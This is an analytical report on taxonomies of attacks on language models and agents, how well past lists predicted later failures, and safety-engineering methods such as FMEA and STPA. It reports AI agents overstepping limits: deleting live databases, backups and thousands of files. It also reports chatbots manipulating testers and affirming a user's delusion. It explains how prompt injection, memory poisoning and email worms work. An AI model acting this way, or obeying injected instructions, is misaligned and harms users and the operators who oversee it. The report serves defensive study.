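They took 932 papers, dated from early 2023 to April 2026, from a database of research on language model security. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted 6,366 mentions of attacks from 863 of the papers and found none in the other 69. The researchers merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 groups. They arranged these in a tree with 507 end categories, of which 430 are types of attack and 77 are methods for generating attacks.

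They also placed every leaf in a matrix. The rows are the attacker's goals, based on four of the STRIDE categories, and the columns are the defences the attack gets past.

| Column | Defence that the attack gets past |
|---|---|
| Instructional | The priority of the developer's instructions |
| Persuasion | Safety training |
| Obfuscation | Filters on the input |
| Cross-modal | Safeguards that work only on text |
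| Indirect injection | The boundary between trusted and outside content |
| Model internals | Protection of the model's architecture and internal processing |

Here are the numbers of leaves in each cell. An asterisk marks a cell that at least one of three major benchmarks tests.

| Attacker's aim | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals | Total |
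|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training (T) | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 | 377 |
| Hijack the system or its tools (E) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 | 68 |
| Steal information (I) | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 | 35 |
| Disrupt the service (D) | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 27 |

The first row contains about three quarters of the leaves. Its share of attack groups fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, as researchers paid more attention to agents.

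The zero for theft of information by indirect injection can't be right. Iyer and colleagues call this a gap in the literature, but two of the benchmarks test it, one with 544 cases. The attack on the email assistant, in which a hidden instruction makes it send the owner's mail to a stranger, also belongs in this cell. The papers evidently contained such attacks, but the researchers put them on leaves in other cells. An engineer who treated the empty cell as a sign of low risk would make a serious mistake.

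### How reliable is the sorting?

A language model assigned 95% of the attack groups to leaves, so the taxonomy depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Iyer and colleagues checked it in several ways.

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judged the model's choice of leaf | 200 attacks | 92% correct |
| Two experts classified the same attacks | 115 attacks | 70% agreed on the leaf, 86% on the matrix cell |
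| Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the classification | 200 attacks | 63% agreed on the leaf, 81% on the cell, 95% on the row |
| An expert looked for attacks in the papers | 13 papers | The model found 76 of 85, with no false ones |

The rows are therefore fairly dependable, but the individual leaves are much less so. Even the 92% depends on how strict the judge is. On the attacks both experts examined, one accepted 92% of the model's choices and the other only 72%, usually because the second expert wanted a more specific leaf. All nine attacks the model missed were lesser-known ones, which is worrying for anyone using the data to look for new threats.

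Inconsistent naming can also inflate counts of attacks. Zou and colleagues' method for finding suffixes appears under 29 names in 376 papers, so someone counting names would count it as 29 attacks.

Sixty leaves have the opposite problem, with at least ten distinct techniques in each. The largest, for altered images, has 126. Iyer and colleagues propose dividing it into four, including one for patches stuck onto a picture and one for text drawn inside it. These could need different defences, so an engineer can't tell from the current leaf what to change.

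### How much is new?

Iyer and colleagues conclude that about 18% of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy. Their figures by half-year show where this comes from.

| Period | Papers with attacks | Mentions of attacks | Presented as new | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 3 | 21 | 11 | 52.4% |
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% |
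| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% |
| January–April 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% |
| All periods together | 863 | 6,366 | 1,173 | 18.4% |

The 18% is the share of all mentions in which a paper presents an attack as its own. Most of the other 82% are references to earlier attacks. If another hundred papers cited Zou and colleagues, the share would fall even though the number of new attacks stayed the same. Of the 2,521 distinct groups, 1,133 (45%) count as new.

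A new attack doesn't necessarily need a new leaf, either. The leaf for Zou and colleagues' method contains 67 attacks, 27 of which were new when published. Those 27 are variations on a known idea, and a team that had defended against the idea might have been ready for some of them. The 18% therefore doesn't measure how often attackers use a method that a taxonomy doesn't cover.

Only 161 of the 2,521 groups matched no leaf, and Iyer and colleagues found no new type of attack among them. But they designed the tree around these same papers, so this only shows that it fits attacks that were already known. The dated records would allow a better test, which is to count how many of the 851 attacks presented as new since the end of 2024 belong to leaves that already contained an attack by then. This would still favour the taxonomy somewhat, since they drew its boundaries in 2026, but it would come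 much closer to measuring how many later attacks the taxonomy would have covered in advance.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Developers often judge a model's safety by its results on public benchmarks. HarmBench tests jailbreaks with 18 attack methods. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether hidden instructions can make an agent misuse its tools or give away data. Together the three cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if we exclude two that HarmBench tests only lightly. Adding three more benchmarks didn't cover any more cells.

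Iyer and colleagues also report that the three benchmarks have no cells in common. But in their own matrix, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, and only HarmBench has no overlap with the others.

The benchmarks cover only a quarter of the cells, but those cells contain about 80% of the leaves, so the gap in testing may matter less than the cell count suggests. Four of the 18 untested cells contain no leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of leaves reflects what researchers like to study rather than what threatens a company.

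The missing row on service disruption supports their view. One published attack makes reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving the right answer. A benchmark that only checks answers for harmful content would record no problem, but the company would have to pay for the extra computing. STRIDE would have helped here, because an engineer going through its letters would have reached denial of service and asked what happens if a request takes a lot of computing to answer, which none of the six benchmarks tests.

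### Papers are not incidents

All these counts come from research papers, so they measure what researchers publish, not what attackers do. The corpus has only three papers with attacks from the first half of 2023, when DAN and similar jailbreaks were spreading on social media.

Records of when an attack first appeared and who invented it can also be wrong. Iyer and colleagues checked 100 of the sources that their data gives for attacks and found 14 errors. Many of these credited the first academic paper to study an attack, when users had invented it. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) instead used interviews with 28 people who tried to break models. Its five groups of strategies include fiction and imagined worlds, much like the jailbreaks from ChatGPT's first day.

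### The 106 empty leaves

The taxonomy has 106 leaves that contain no attack from the corpus. Iyer and colleagues wrote these leaves by hand. If they did so by reasoning about what could go wrong, the empty leaves amount to a forecast with a known date, which is rare in this field.

But the study gives two accounts of where these leaves came from. The main text describes the attacks as either documented elsewhere or derivable by reasoning about threats, while an appendix describes all 106 as documented. If an attack was already documented, its absence from the corpus shows a gap in the corpus and doesn't show that the method predicted the attack. The main text gives two examples, a message hidden in sound and an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation. Researchers had demonstrated the calendar attack on Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in August 2025, nine months before the study, so at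 least that leaf can't count as foresight.

Anyone testing the forecast should first search for each of the 106 and remove those already described by May 2026. If 60 remain and 15 of them have occurred by the end of 2028, the list's precision would be 15/60, or 25%. To calculate recall, the tester would also need every other new kind of attack from the same period, including those for which the tree had no leaf.

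Some correct predictions would deserve little credit. A calendar invitation is just another document that the assistant reads, so the defences that work for a hostile email should mostly work for it too. Someone could easily write fifty leaves of this kind by naming fifty file formats, and many would come true without having helped anybody. A leaf should count only if it would have led an engineer to a defence that the existing leaves didn't suggest.

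Publishing the taxonomy may also influence the result. Iyer and colleagues released it so that others could find gaps and fill them, and a researcher looking for a topic could pick an empty leaf and build the attack. A test that counted only papers would then include attacks prompted by the taxonomy among its successful predictions. Real incidents are less affected by this problem, though criminals can read the taxonomy too.

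## How well did taxonomies written in advance predict later failures?

The 106 empty leaves from May 2026 are too recent to score, but four earlier lists are old enough. Microsoft published one in 2019 and another in 2025, researchers at DeepMind published one in 2022, and the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection contained the fourth. A prediction on such a list can come true in a mock-up, in a product in use, or in a real attack. If none of these has happened, the prediction may be wrong, early or hard to observe.

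### Was prompt injection on Microsoft's 2019 list?

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of attack on machine learning systems and 6 kinds of unintended failure. More than 200 papers on attacks had come out in two years, and engineers and lawyers had no common vocabulary for them. The researchers tested a draft with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, then revised it. Nearly all their examples come from published research, so the list mostly records what other researchers had already done. It can still be tested by checking whether those attacks later worked against language models.

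The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" don't appear, but two entries come close. One is the perturbation attack, in which someone modifies a query to get the response they want. That definition covers any jailbreak that rewords a request, but in the examples (noise added to an X-ray, altered characters in a text for translation and a doctored speech recording) the attacker wants the model to make a mistake. Like the ATLAS entry on evasion, it therefore gave little warning of role-play jailbreaks.

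The other entry is reprogramming, in which a crafted query gets a system to do a task its creator never intended. Researchers had made an image classifier count squares, and they imagined a spammer using a photo service's classifier to solve the puzzles that keep bots out of websites. Reprogramming resembles direct prompt injection, such as getting a bank's chatbot to write limericks. But the 2019 attack needed software to search for the right pixel pattern, and nothing in the entry suggested that a customer might one day be able to type the request.

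Neither entry covers indirect prompt injection, because in both of them the attacker sends the query.

The most far-sighted part of the list may be a column on whether each attack breaks the usual rules of access. Perturbation, reprogramming and five other attacks don't, because the attacker sends a query just as any other user would. Analysts faced the same problem years later when they tried to classify jailbreaks as elevation of privilege. An engineer who took this column seriously in 2019 would have known that logins and permissions couldn't stop such attacks.

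| Result | Entries on the 2019 list |
|---|---|
| Later confirmed | Perturbation (optimised images and suffixes, 2023); side effects (an agent reset its email account to delete one message, 2026); supply chain, on a broad reading (PyTorch, 2022) |
| Right idea, but little practical help | Reprogramming (direct prompt injection and jailbreaks) |
| Already happening in 2019 | Poisoned training data (Tay, 2016); reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted |
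| Not scored | The other 11, including model theft and backdoors |
| Missing | Indirect prompt injection, invented facts, misuse by ordinary users |

Whether the PyTorch attack counts as predicted depends on whether we go by the entries' titles or their definitions. The attacker planted a malicious software package, which matches the title of the supply chain entry. But that entry's definition describes an attacker who tampers with a model that developers download, and a separate entry covers bugs in the software a model relies on, so the attack fits neither definition.

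The entry on side effects was a better prediction. Its example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box. The agent that reset its email account failed in much the same way.

### Harms that had not happened yet

Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) labelled each risk in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* as observed or anticipated, which makes their forecasts easier to check. They held workshops at DeepMind to think of risks, then searched the literature for any they had missed. Ten of the 21 risks they count are anticipated, meaning that nobody had yet observed them in language models but they seemed likely enough to deserve attention. Most of the thinking predates the 2022 paper, as a longer version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), dates the work to between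 autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT.

| Anticipated risk | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, 2025–26 | Confirmed |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Misuse reported in the media from January 2023 | Confirmed |
| Chatbots that draw out private information | Bing Chat coaxed a name out of a tester, 2023 | Demonstrated |
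| Chatbots that nudge, deceive or manipulate | Bing Chat invented a deadline to hurry a tester, 2023 | Demonstrated |
| Over-reliance on human-like chatbots | Shostack's 2026 prompts include it, without counting cases | Plausible |
| Inferring private traits, such as sexuality | Victims may never learn that anyone did it | Not scored |
| Surveillance and censorship | Those responsible have reason to hide it | Not scored |
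| Inequality and worse jobs | The entry gives no date or size | Not scored |
| Less income for artists and writers | The entry gives no date or size | Not scored |
| Unequal access to the benefits | True of almost any new technology | Can hardly fail |

The entry on cyberattacks was specific enough to deserve credit as a prediction. It warned that coding tools might make it cheaper to develop malware that changes its features to avoid detection. Most accounts in Anthropic's study used Claude to develop attack tools, and most used it to disguise files or code. But the entry is about writing code and doesn't mention an agent that carries out the break-in itself, as in the GTG-1002 campaign.

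In their fraud entry, Weidinger and colleagues predicted personalised scam emails, imitation of a person's writing, and conversations that keep a victim engaged over several messages. Many of the cases that Marchal and colleagues later collected involved fake pictures or cloned voices instead. Weidinger and colleagues had excluded models that combine language with other media, so it would be unfair to call the omission a mistake. But a company that relied only on the taxonomy in 2022 would have been unprepared for a cloned voice on the phone. A test of recall therefore needs to specify whether it covers all incidents or only those within the taxonomy's scope.

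The entry on jobs makes a testable forecast that widespread unemployment is relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. Its greater concern is that most of the new jobs will be badly paid, such as moderating a model's output. Anyone scoring the forecast would first have to decide how long the medium term is and which jobs a language model created.

The taxonomy omits prompt injection and jailbreaks. Its section on malicious uses covers people who use a model to harm others, but not people who take over someone else's model. Researchers demonstrated prompt injection in September 2022, three months after the paper's publication. The taxonomy lists harms rather than how they come about, which helps its entries stay relevant as the technology changes. For example, "fraud" applies whether the scammer writes the email or hijacks the victim's assistant. But an engineer won't learn from that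 entry that the assistant shouldn't obey instructions in the emails it summarises.

### Conventional threats applied to prompts

In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection and tried to work out what attackers would do with it. They took an existing taxonomy of cyber threats and considered how each kind would work against a model that reads text from strangers. The resulting six classes are information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. The researchers also compared the attack to earlier work on hijacking what a model does, the idea behind "reprogramming" on Microsoft's 2019 list, but noted that prompt injection takes much less skill.

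They had built mock applications with search, email, an address book and memory before companies released similar products. When Bing Chat came out, they tested some attacks on it too, using pages stored on their own computer so that other people's assistants wouldn't read them. They had therefore demonstrated most of their predictions, but it remained to be seen whether the same effects appeared elsewhere.

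| Predicted effect | Tested in the paper on | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the user's data | Bing Chat and a mock-up | ChatGPT with a plugin, 2023 (researchers) |
| Fraud | Bing Chat | None dated |
| Instructions that persist in memory | Mock-up | May 2024 (researchers), February 2026 (attackers) |
| Remote control | Mock-up | Two promptware cases by January 2026 |
| A worm that spreads by email | Mock-up | Lateral movement in 11 promptware cases, though not always by copying itself |
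| Biased answers and hidden advertising | Bing Chat | An instruction on Shostack's website to praise his courses, 2026 |
| Slow or useless answers | Bing Chat | An attack that makes reasoning models write up to 46 times as much, by 2026 (researchers) |

The memory attack is the clearest example of a successful prediction. Greshake and colleagues gave a mock assistant a place to store notes, and hostile text caused it to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation, when it began following the attacker's instructions again. Microsoft confirmed malicious use of memory poisoning three years later. Counting from this paper, MITRE took 31 months to add memory poisoning to ATLAS, not 16.

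The worm was also a specific prediction. The mock email assistant read a hostile message, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, so that their assistants could do the same. A developer who read this in 2023 could have required the user's approval before an assistant wrote to a list of contacts. The prediction was therefore more useful than the paper's claim that all known cyber threats could conceivably carry over to language models, which is almost impossible to disprove.

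The evidence for fraud and persuasion is weaker. The researchers told Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a gift card, and the chatbot added, without being told to, that the offer would soon expire. But the researchers played the victims themselves, so the tests don't show how many people would fall for it. They also didn't measure success rates. In their tests on a coding assistant, the attack worked much less well inside larger programs.

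The paper predicts more briefly that attackers of future systems would hide instructions in images, spread injections from one agent to another, and deceive an agent that supervises others. The researchers had already used images to influence a small image-reading model, though not reliably. The paper has no class for malicious tools. Its attackers plant text where a legitimate tool will find it, whereas in the WhatsApp attack of 2025 the instructions were in the malicious tool's own description.

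### Microsoft's forecast for agents

Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures offers a better test than the other lists because the same organisation published a forecast, tested agents for a year and then revised the forecast. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published version 1, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. Their team included Siva Kumar, the lead author of the 2019 list. They interviewed outside developers, worked with teams across Microsoft and considered both existing and planned agents. They listed 27 failure modes. They classed 10 as novel, meaning unique to agents, and 17 as existing, meaning known from other AI systems but more serious in agents.

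Microsoft said at the time that work on version 1 began with failures its red team had already found in the company's own agents. The paper doesn't mark which entries these were, so some of its correct predictions may describe failures that had already been seen.

Its case study, for example, is an experiment the team had already run. They built an email assistant with OpenAI's GPT-4o and let it choose what to store in memory. They then emailed it an instruction to send an outsider copies of future replies about the company's code. The attack worked in 4 out of 10 later emails and failed in the rest because the assistant didn't check its memory. When they told the assistant to check its memory before every reply, the success rate rose above 80%.

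Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, from June 2026, announced version 2 and described what the red team had found since version 1 in 2025. Version 1 had included three of the five failures that the findings emphasise. These were bypassing human approval, which testers exploited most consistently, and indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning, which were also frequent and often occurred together. The other two were planting misleading information early in a session, which testers found effective, and getting the agent to reveal how it worked, which many of their most damaging attacks relied on.

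| Result | Entries in version 1 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed by Microsoft's red team | Bypassing human approval, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning |
| Confirmed by other cases | Malicious functions (the Postmark tool, September 2025); excessive agency and incorrect permissions (tests in *Agents of Chaos*, February 2026) |
| Some support from research | Malicious agents that join a system |
| Not scored | Most of the others, including loss of knowledge within an organisation |
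| Missing | Contaminated sessions, disclosure of how the agent works, attacks through the screen, a person who poses as the owner |

The Postmark tool, which secretly copied emails to its maker, closely matches a scenario in version 1 in which an attacker alters a plugin to send documents to the attacker's server.

Version 1 has entries for agents that impersonate other agents or people but, surprisingly, none for a person who impersonates an agent's owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher impersonated the owner by changing a display name and got administrative access. Version 2's additions don't cover this attack either, although an engineer using STRIDE would have found it under spoofing.

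Microsoft's red team provided the strongest evidence for failures that were already known. Its three most frequent successes all came from existing failure modes, and the findings in its announcement don't name any of the ten novel ones. Version 1 of the taxonomy therefore did well at judging which known problems would get worse, but there is little published evidence about its guesses at new ones. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, offers some support for those guesses. It describes how a malicious agent can win another agent's trust over many messages and adapt when an approach fails.

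Bryan also made a narrower prediction. According to the news article *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), he named four entries in May 2025 as the most immediate challenges: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, bypassing human approval and memory poisoning. The red team went on to find the last three more often than any others. Someone choosing 4 of the 27 entries at random would include all three only about once in 730 tries. Bryan was drawing on experience of testing agents, which is a legitimate basis for a forecast. His ranking also gave companies a place to start, which a list of 27 equal entries doesn't. Agent compromise is harder to score because almost any successful attack on an agent could count.

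### Which of the seven additions were new?

Version 2 added seven failure modes. An addition counts as a new class here if it suggests a defence that version 1's entries didn't.

| Addition | What happens | Closest entry in version 1 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool or prompt template from a supplier contains hostile instructions | Malicious functions, poisoning of newly deployed agents | Refinement |
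| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task replace the agent's aim | Agent compromise | Refinement |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent in charge believes it | Agent impersonation, incorrect permissions | Refinement |
| Visual attack | An agent that operates a screen reads instructions a person wouldn't notice | Indirect prompt injection | New class |
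| Session contamination | Early information biases the agent's later steps, none of which looks suspicious | Memory poisoning, multi-agent jailbreaks | New class |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A hostile tool description or server changes how the agent behaves | Malicious functions | Borderline |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or rules for seeking approval | None | New class |

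Version 1 of Microsoft's taxonomy already described an attacker who adds text to the instructions of every newly deployed agent. The 2026 entry on supply chain compromise usefully extends this to outside suppliers. Microsoft calls this kind of compromise novel because the attacker changes an agent's behaviour with ordinary language instead of malicious code, but the attack in version 1 did the same. The entry also overlaps with MCP and plugin abuse, since a hostile tool description from a public registry fits both categories.

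MCP and plugin abuse is a borderline case because version 1 warned that a tool's response could contain new instructions. An engineer who read that warning would have had reason to distrust the tool's output, but might still have trusted its description. Checking descriptions whenever they change is a separate defence.

Microsoft sees no meaningful precedent in version 1 for visual attacks, although that version's entry on indirect prompt injection covers any data source an agent reads. An engineer wouldn't have got the idea from that entry to compare what the agent reads on a screen with what a person can see there. Greshake and colleagues had predicted instructions hidden in images two years before version 1 and had also raised the possibility of deceiving a supervising agent, so Microsoft could have taken both ideas from published work.

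The team also knew about attacks that build up over a conversation. Russinovich, who introduced the Crescendo jailbreak in April 2024, co-wrote version 1, and the paper mentions Crescendo as a way to jailbreak a group of agents. It doesn't cover the same gradual approach against a single agent at work. Checking each message or saved memory isn't enough to stop that kind of attack, and the developer has to track where the information in a session came from.

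Version 1's most instructive omission is disclosure of capabilities, although researchers had been getting chatbots to reveal their hidden instructions since 2022. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from language models unless being an agent added something new, which may explain the omission. Microsoft now considers such disclosure mostly an embarrassment for a chatbot but a danger for an agent, because an attacker who knows the agent's tools and approval rules can plan around them. Version 1 didn't list the ways of getting this kind of knowledge, although in one of its scenarios the attacker works out how a group of agents is organised before writing a jailbreak.

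All seven additions relied on technology that was already known in April 2025. Invariant Labs demonstrated the WhatsApp attack through MCP that month, and agents that operate screens existed in research. People then began using these technologies more widely. Microsoft counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025, and 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace for OpenClaw, which came out in January 2026. A forecaster in 2025 could have described most of these attacks, but would have had more trouble predicting which technology would become popular enough to attract them.

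Version 1 covered three of the seven later additions if a broad entry gets credit for its refinements, or four if MCP and plugin abuse is included, but it covered none if only a separate entry counts. The more generous count better reflects what the taxonomy offered an engineer who thought carefully about each entry, while the stricter count better reflects what it offered one who used it as a checklist.

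### The missing failures, and who does the marking

Microsoft says the year of testing confirmed some of version 1's predictions and falsified others. Its announcement doesn't name the falsified ones, so nobody can calculate version 1's precision from it. Naming them would be especially useful to companies that have spent money defending against unlikely attacks.

It is also unclear what would falsify an entry. Version 1 predicts that an organisation could forget how to keep its own accounts after handing them over to agents. A red team that tests a product for a few weeks can neither confirm nor rule this out. Testing can show that an attack is harder than expected or does less damage, but that wouldn't refute most entries, which only claim that a failure is possible. A version with rough likelihoods and dates would be easier to prove wrong and more useful for deciding what to fix first.

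The red team's results also depend on where it looked. Suppose testers spend 90 days on failures from a list and 10 days on anything else, and find one problem a day in both cases. Then 90% of their findings will be on the list, even if the list contains only half of all failures. Microsoft recommended version 1 as a guide for testing agents, and now advises red teams to make tests for all seven additions mandatory. If the next round finds many contaminated sessions, part of the reason will be that more people tested for them. Giving some testers no list would show how large this effect is.

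*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures involving AI agents, assigns at least one of OWASP's ten categories of agent risk to each of 451 records. This is another perfect fit after the fact, helped by broad categories and by allowing several for each record. But someone who hadn't worked on Microsoft's taxonomy could use the registry to score that taxonomy, by checking the records from after April 2025 against the exact wording of version 1.

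Anyone checking a taxonomy's predictions against the registry would first have to decide what counts as an incident. The registry includes research demonstrations as well as attacks, and the difference isn't always clear. In one record labelled as a demonstration, an attacker's code ran on the computers of 16 people who hadn't agreed to take part.

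## Can these methods find failures that have no attacker?

STRIDE, attack trees and ATT&CK all start from someone who wants to cause harm, but many failures involve no such person. Software has classified 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database by intent, labelling 560 (57%) unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 unclear. "Intentional" doesn't always mean an attack, because the label also covers a company that deliberately builds a deceptive product. The category for malicious actors and misuse contains 283 incidents (29%), so the share without an attacker is probably between 57% and 71%.

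These figures cover every kind of AI, including driverless cars and face recognition. They also leave out part of the database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that it held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, so attackers may account for more of the recent incidents. Reporting is also voluntary, and a company that deleted its own files has little reason to report it.

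### Deleted databases and an agreeable chatbot

In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS when it found an access key in the code, used it to reach the company's live database, and deleted both the database and the backups (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, appears to describe the same case, partly blames questionable cloud infrastructure, and reports that the loss was temporary. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook another developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only some of the data.

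Such accidents are not rare. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells protection for data and agents.

A chatbot can also do harm without deleting anything. Suppose a user believes that his neighbours send him messages with their car headlights, and the chatbot agrees with him night after night. The AI Incident Database has a category for this, "overreliance and unsafe use", but the database's five largest domains account for 948 of its 988 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for this category and several others.

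| Method | What it asks about the database | What it asks about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Who could read the key, or destroy the records? | Who could tamper with the chatbot's answers? |
| Attack tree | How could someone destroy the data and the backups? | How could someone use the chatbot to hurt this user? |
| ATT&CK | Could an intruder find passwords in files, destroy data or prevent its recovery? | Nothing close |

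The questions about the database would have helped PocketOS. An engineer worried about thieves would have taken the key out of the code or limited what it could do, and either measure also stops an agent that isn't malicious. An attack tree for destroying the data would have shown that one key gave access to both the database and the backups. In the July case, the agent already had unrestricted rights, so asking about elevation of privilege probably wouldn't have helped. "Excessive agency", an entry in Microsoft's agent taxonomy, fits that case better.

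For the chatbot, the questions point the wrong way, because nobody is trying to hurt the user. PHANTOM-B's prompt on over-reliance comes closer.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Safety engineers have worked on accidents for much longer than AI developers have. One of their standard methods is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes as bottom-up. The engineer takes each component, asks how it could fail, and predicts the effect. Part of an FMEA for a coding agent might look like this.

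| Component | How it can fail | Effect | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses the wrong database | Live records disappear | Ask a person before any deletion |
| Database | Loses records through a fault | Customers can't place orders | Keep a second copy running |
| Backup | Can't restore the records | The loss is permanent | Practise restoring them, and keep a copy that the agent can't reach |

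Engineers often rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A failure rated 9, 3 and 8 scores 216 out of 1,000. For a language model, the likelihood is a guess, as it was in the attack trees. But the row about backups is useful whatever its score, and it applies whether the cause is an attacker, a careless agent or a fire.

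FMEA works less well when every component does what its designers intended. At PocketOS, the key granted the access it was designed to grant, and the database executed a valid command. A strict analyst wouldn't record either as a failure, although a key with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would have prevented the damage.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI. It adds causes such as automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output) and unclear escalation paths, where people don't know whom to tell about a problem. For systems with several agents, it adds communication failures and "emergent collective behavior".

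### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals, which engineers expected but hadn't mentioned in the software's requirements. The software took these signals for a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

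An analyst using STPA begins with the losses that people want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. The analyst then draws the control loops, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. Next, the analyst asks when each command, or control action, would be unsafe, and finally looks for causes.

Here is a drawing for the coding agent.

```
                 developer
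                   |   ^
  task, approval,  |   |  report
  order to stop    v   |
                coding agent
                   |   ^
  change, delete   |   |  result of each command
                   v   |
            database and backups
```

A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

| Control action | Not given | Wrongly given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes records | A customer's data stays after the customer asked for its removal | The records are live | The backup isn't finished yet | Deletion continues into other folders |
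| Developer approves a command | An urgent repair has to wait | The developer can't see which database it affects | Approval comes before the agent has worked out the details | One approval also covers later commands |
| Developer stops the agent | Nobody is watching | The agent is halfway through a change, which leaves the records inconsistent | The nine seconds are over | – |

The "wrongly given" cell for deletion describes both database accidents. Deletion may also have run too long in another case. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to how Claude Code handled Windows junctions, which are folders that lead to other folders.

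Leveson and Thomas advise describing the real situation in the table and considering mistaken beliefs later, when looking for causes. Deleting live records is unsafe whatever the agent believed they were. The analyst then asks why an agent might do it. Perhaps the result of a command doesn't show which database it came from, or the same key opens both. Each cause suggests a different repair. Nine seconds is too short to rely on the developer to stop the agent, so the company needs a delay before deletions take effect or a copy that the agent can't touch.

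This table benefits from hindsight, but an engineer would have had to fill in the "wrongly given" cell for any agent that can delete data, even before the first accident.

The same questions apply to the chatbot. It might agree with a user's delusion, fail to suggest talking to someone, or let the conversation go on for too many hours. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also counts training, human oversight and regulation as controllers. An engineer could therefore move up a level and ask whether the developer trains the model on user ratings that reward agreement.

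Leveson and Thomas call the four ways "provably complete". That applies only to the headings, and the analyst still has to think of the situations that belong under them, as with tampering in STRIDE. They also report that STPA found every cause that older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. This is close to testing how many real causes a method would find before an accident, but Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook contains references to workshop presentations instead of figures.

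### What has STPA found in AI systems?

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they based on documents that real AI companies had published. They did not use FMEA because it concentrates on how individual components fail.

| Method | Question | One of the findings |
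|---|---|---|
| STECA | Does the published plan assign every duty? | Nobody is named as having the power to pause or restrict an agent |
| STPA | When is a control action unsafe? | The order to stop an agent comes too late, because the signal or the decision is slow |
| FRAM | Can ordinary variations in work add up to a failure? | The agent's explanation of its code influences the person reviewing it |

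The published material describes a 30-minute monitoring delay, 200 times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. It names someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can reduce it.

Carlucci and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone wouldn't have revealed these problems, which is convincing because such tests can't show who in the company has the power to switch the model off. But they didn't compare their findings with a list of agent failures such as Microsoft's, so the study doesn't show how many would have been new to someone who already had such a list. They also had no access to a real company's records, so each duty may have an owner who isn't publicly identified. Nobody has confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

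*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out safety analyses. Some of the hazards it found would also have come up under STRIDE, such as an unlogged call to the model (repudiation) and an altered description that steers the analysis (tampering). Others don't clearly fit any STRIDE category, such as the tool sending out a report while errors remain unresolved, or the model's written rules changing between runs.

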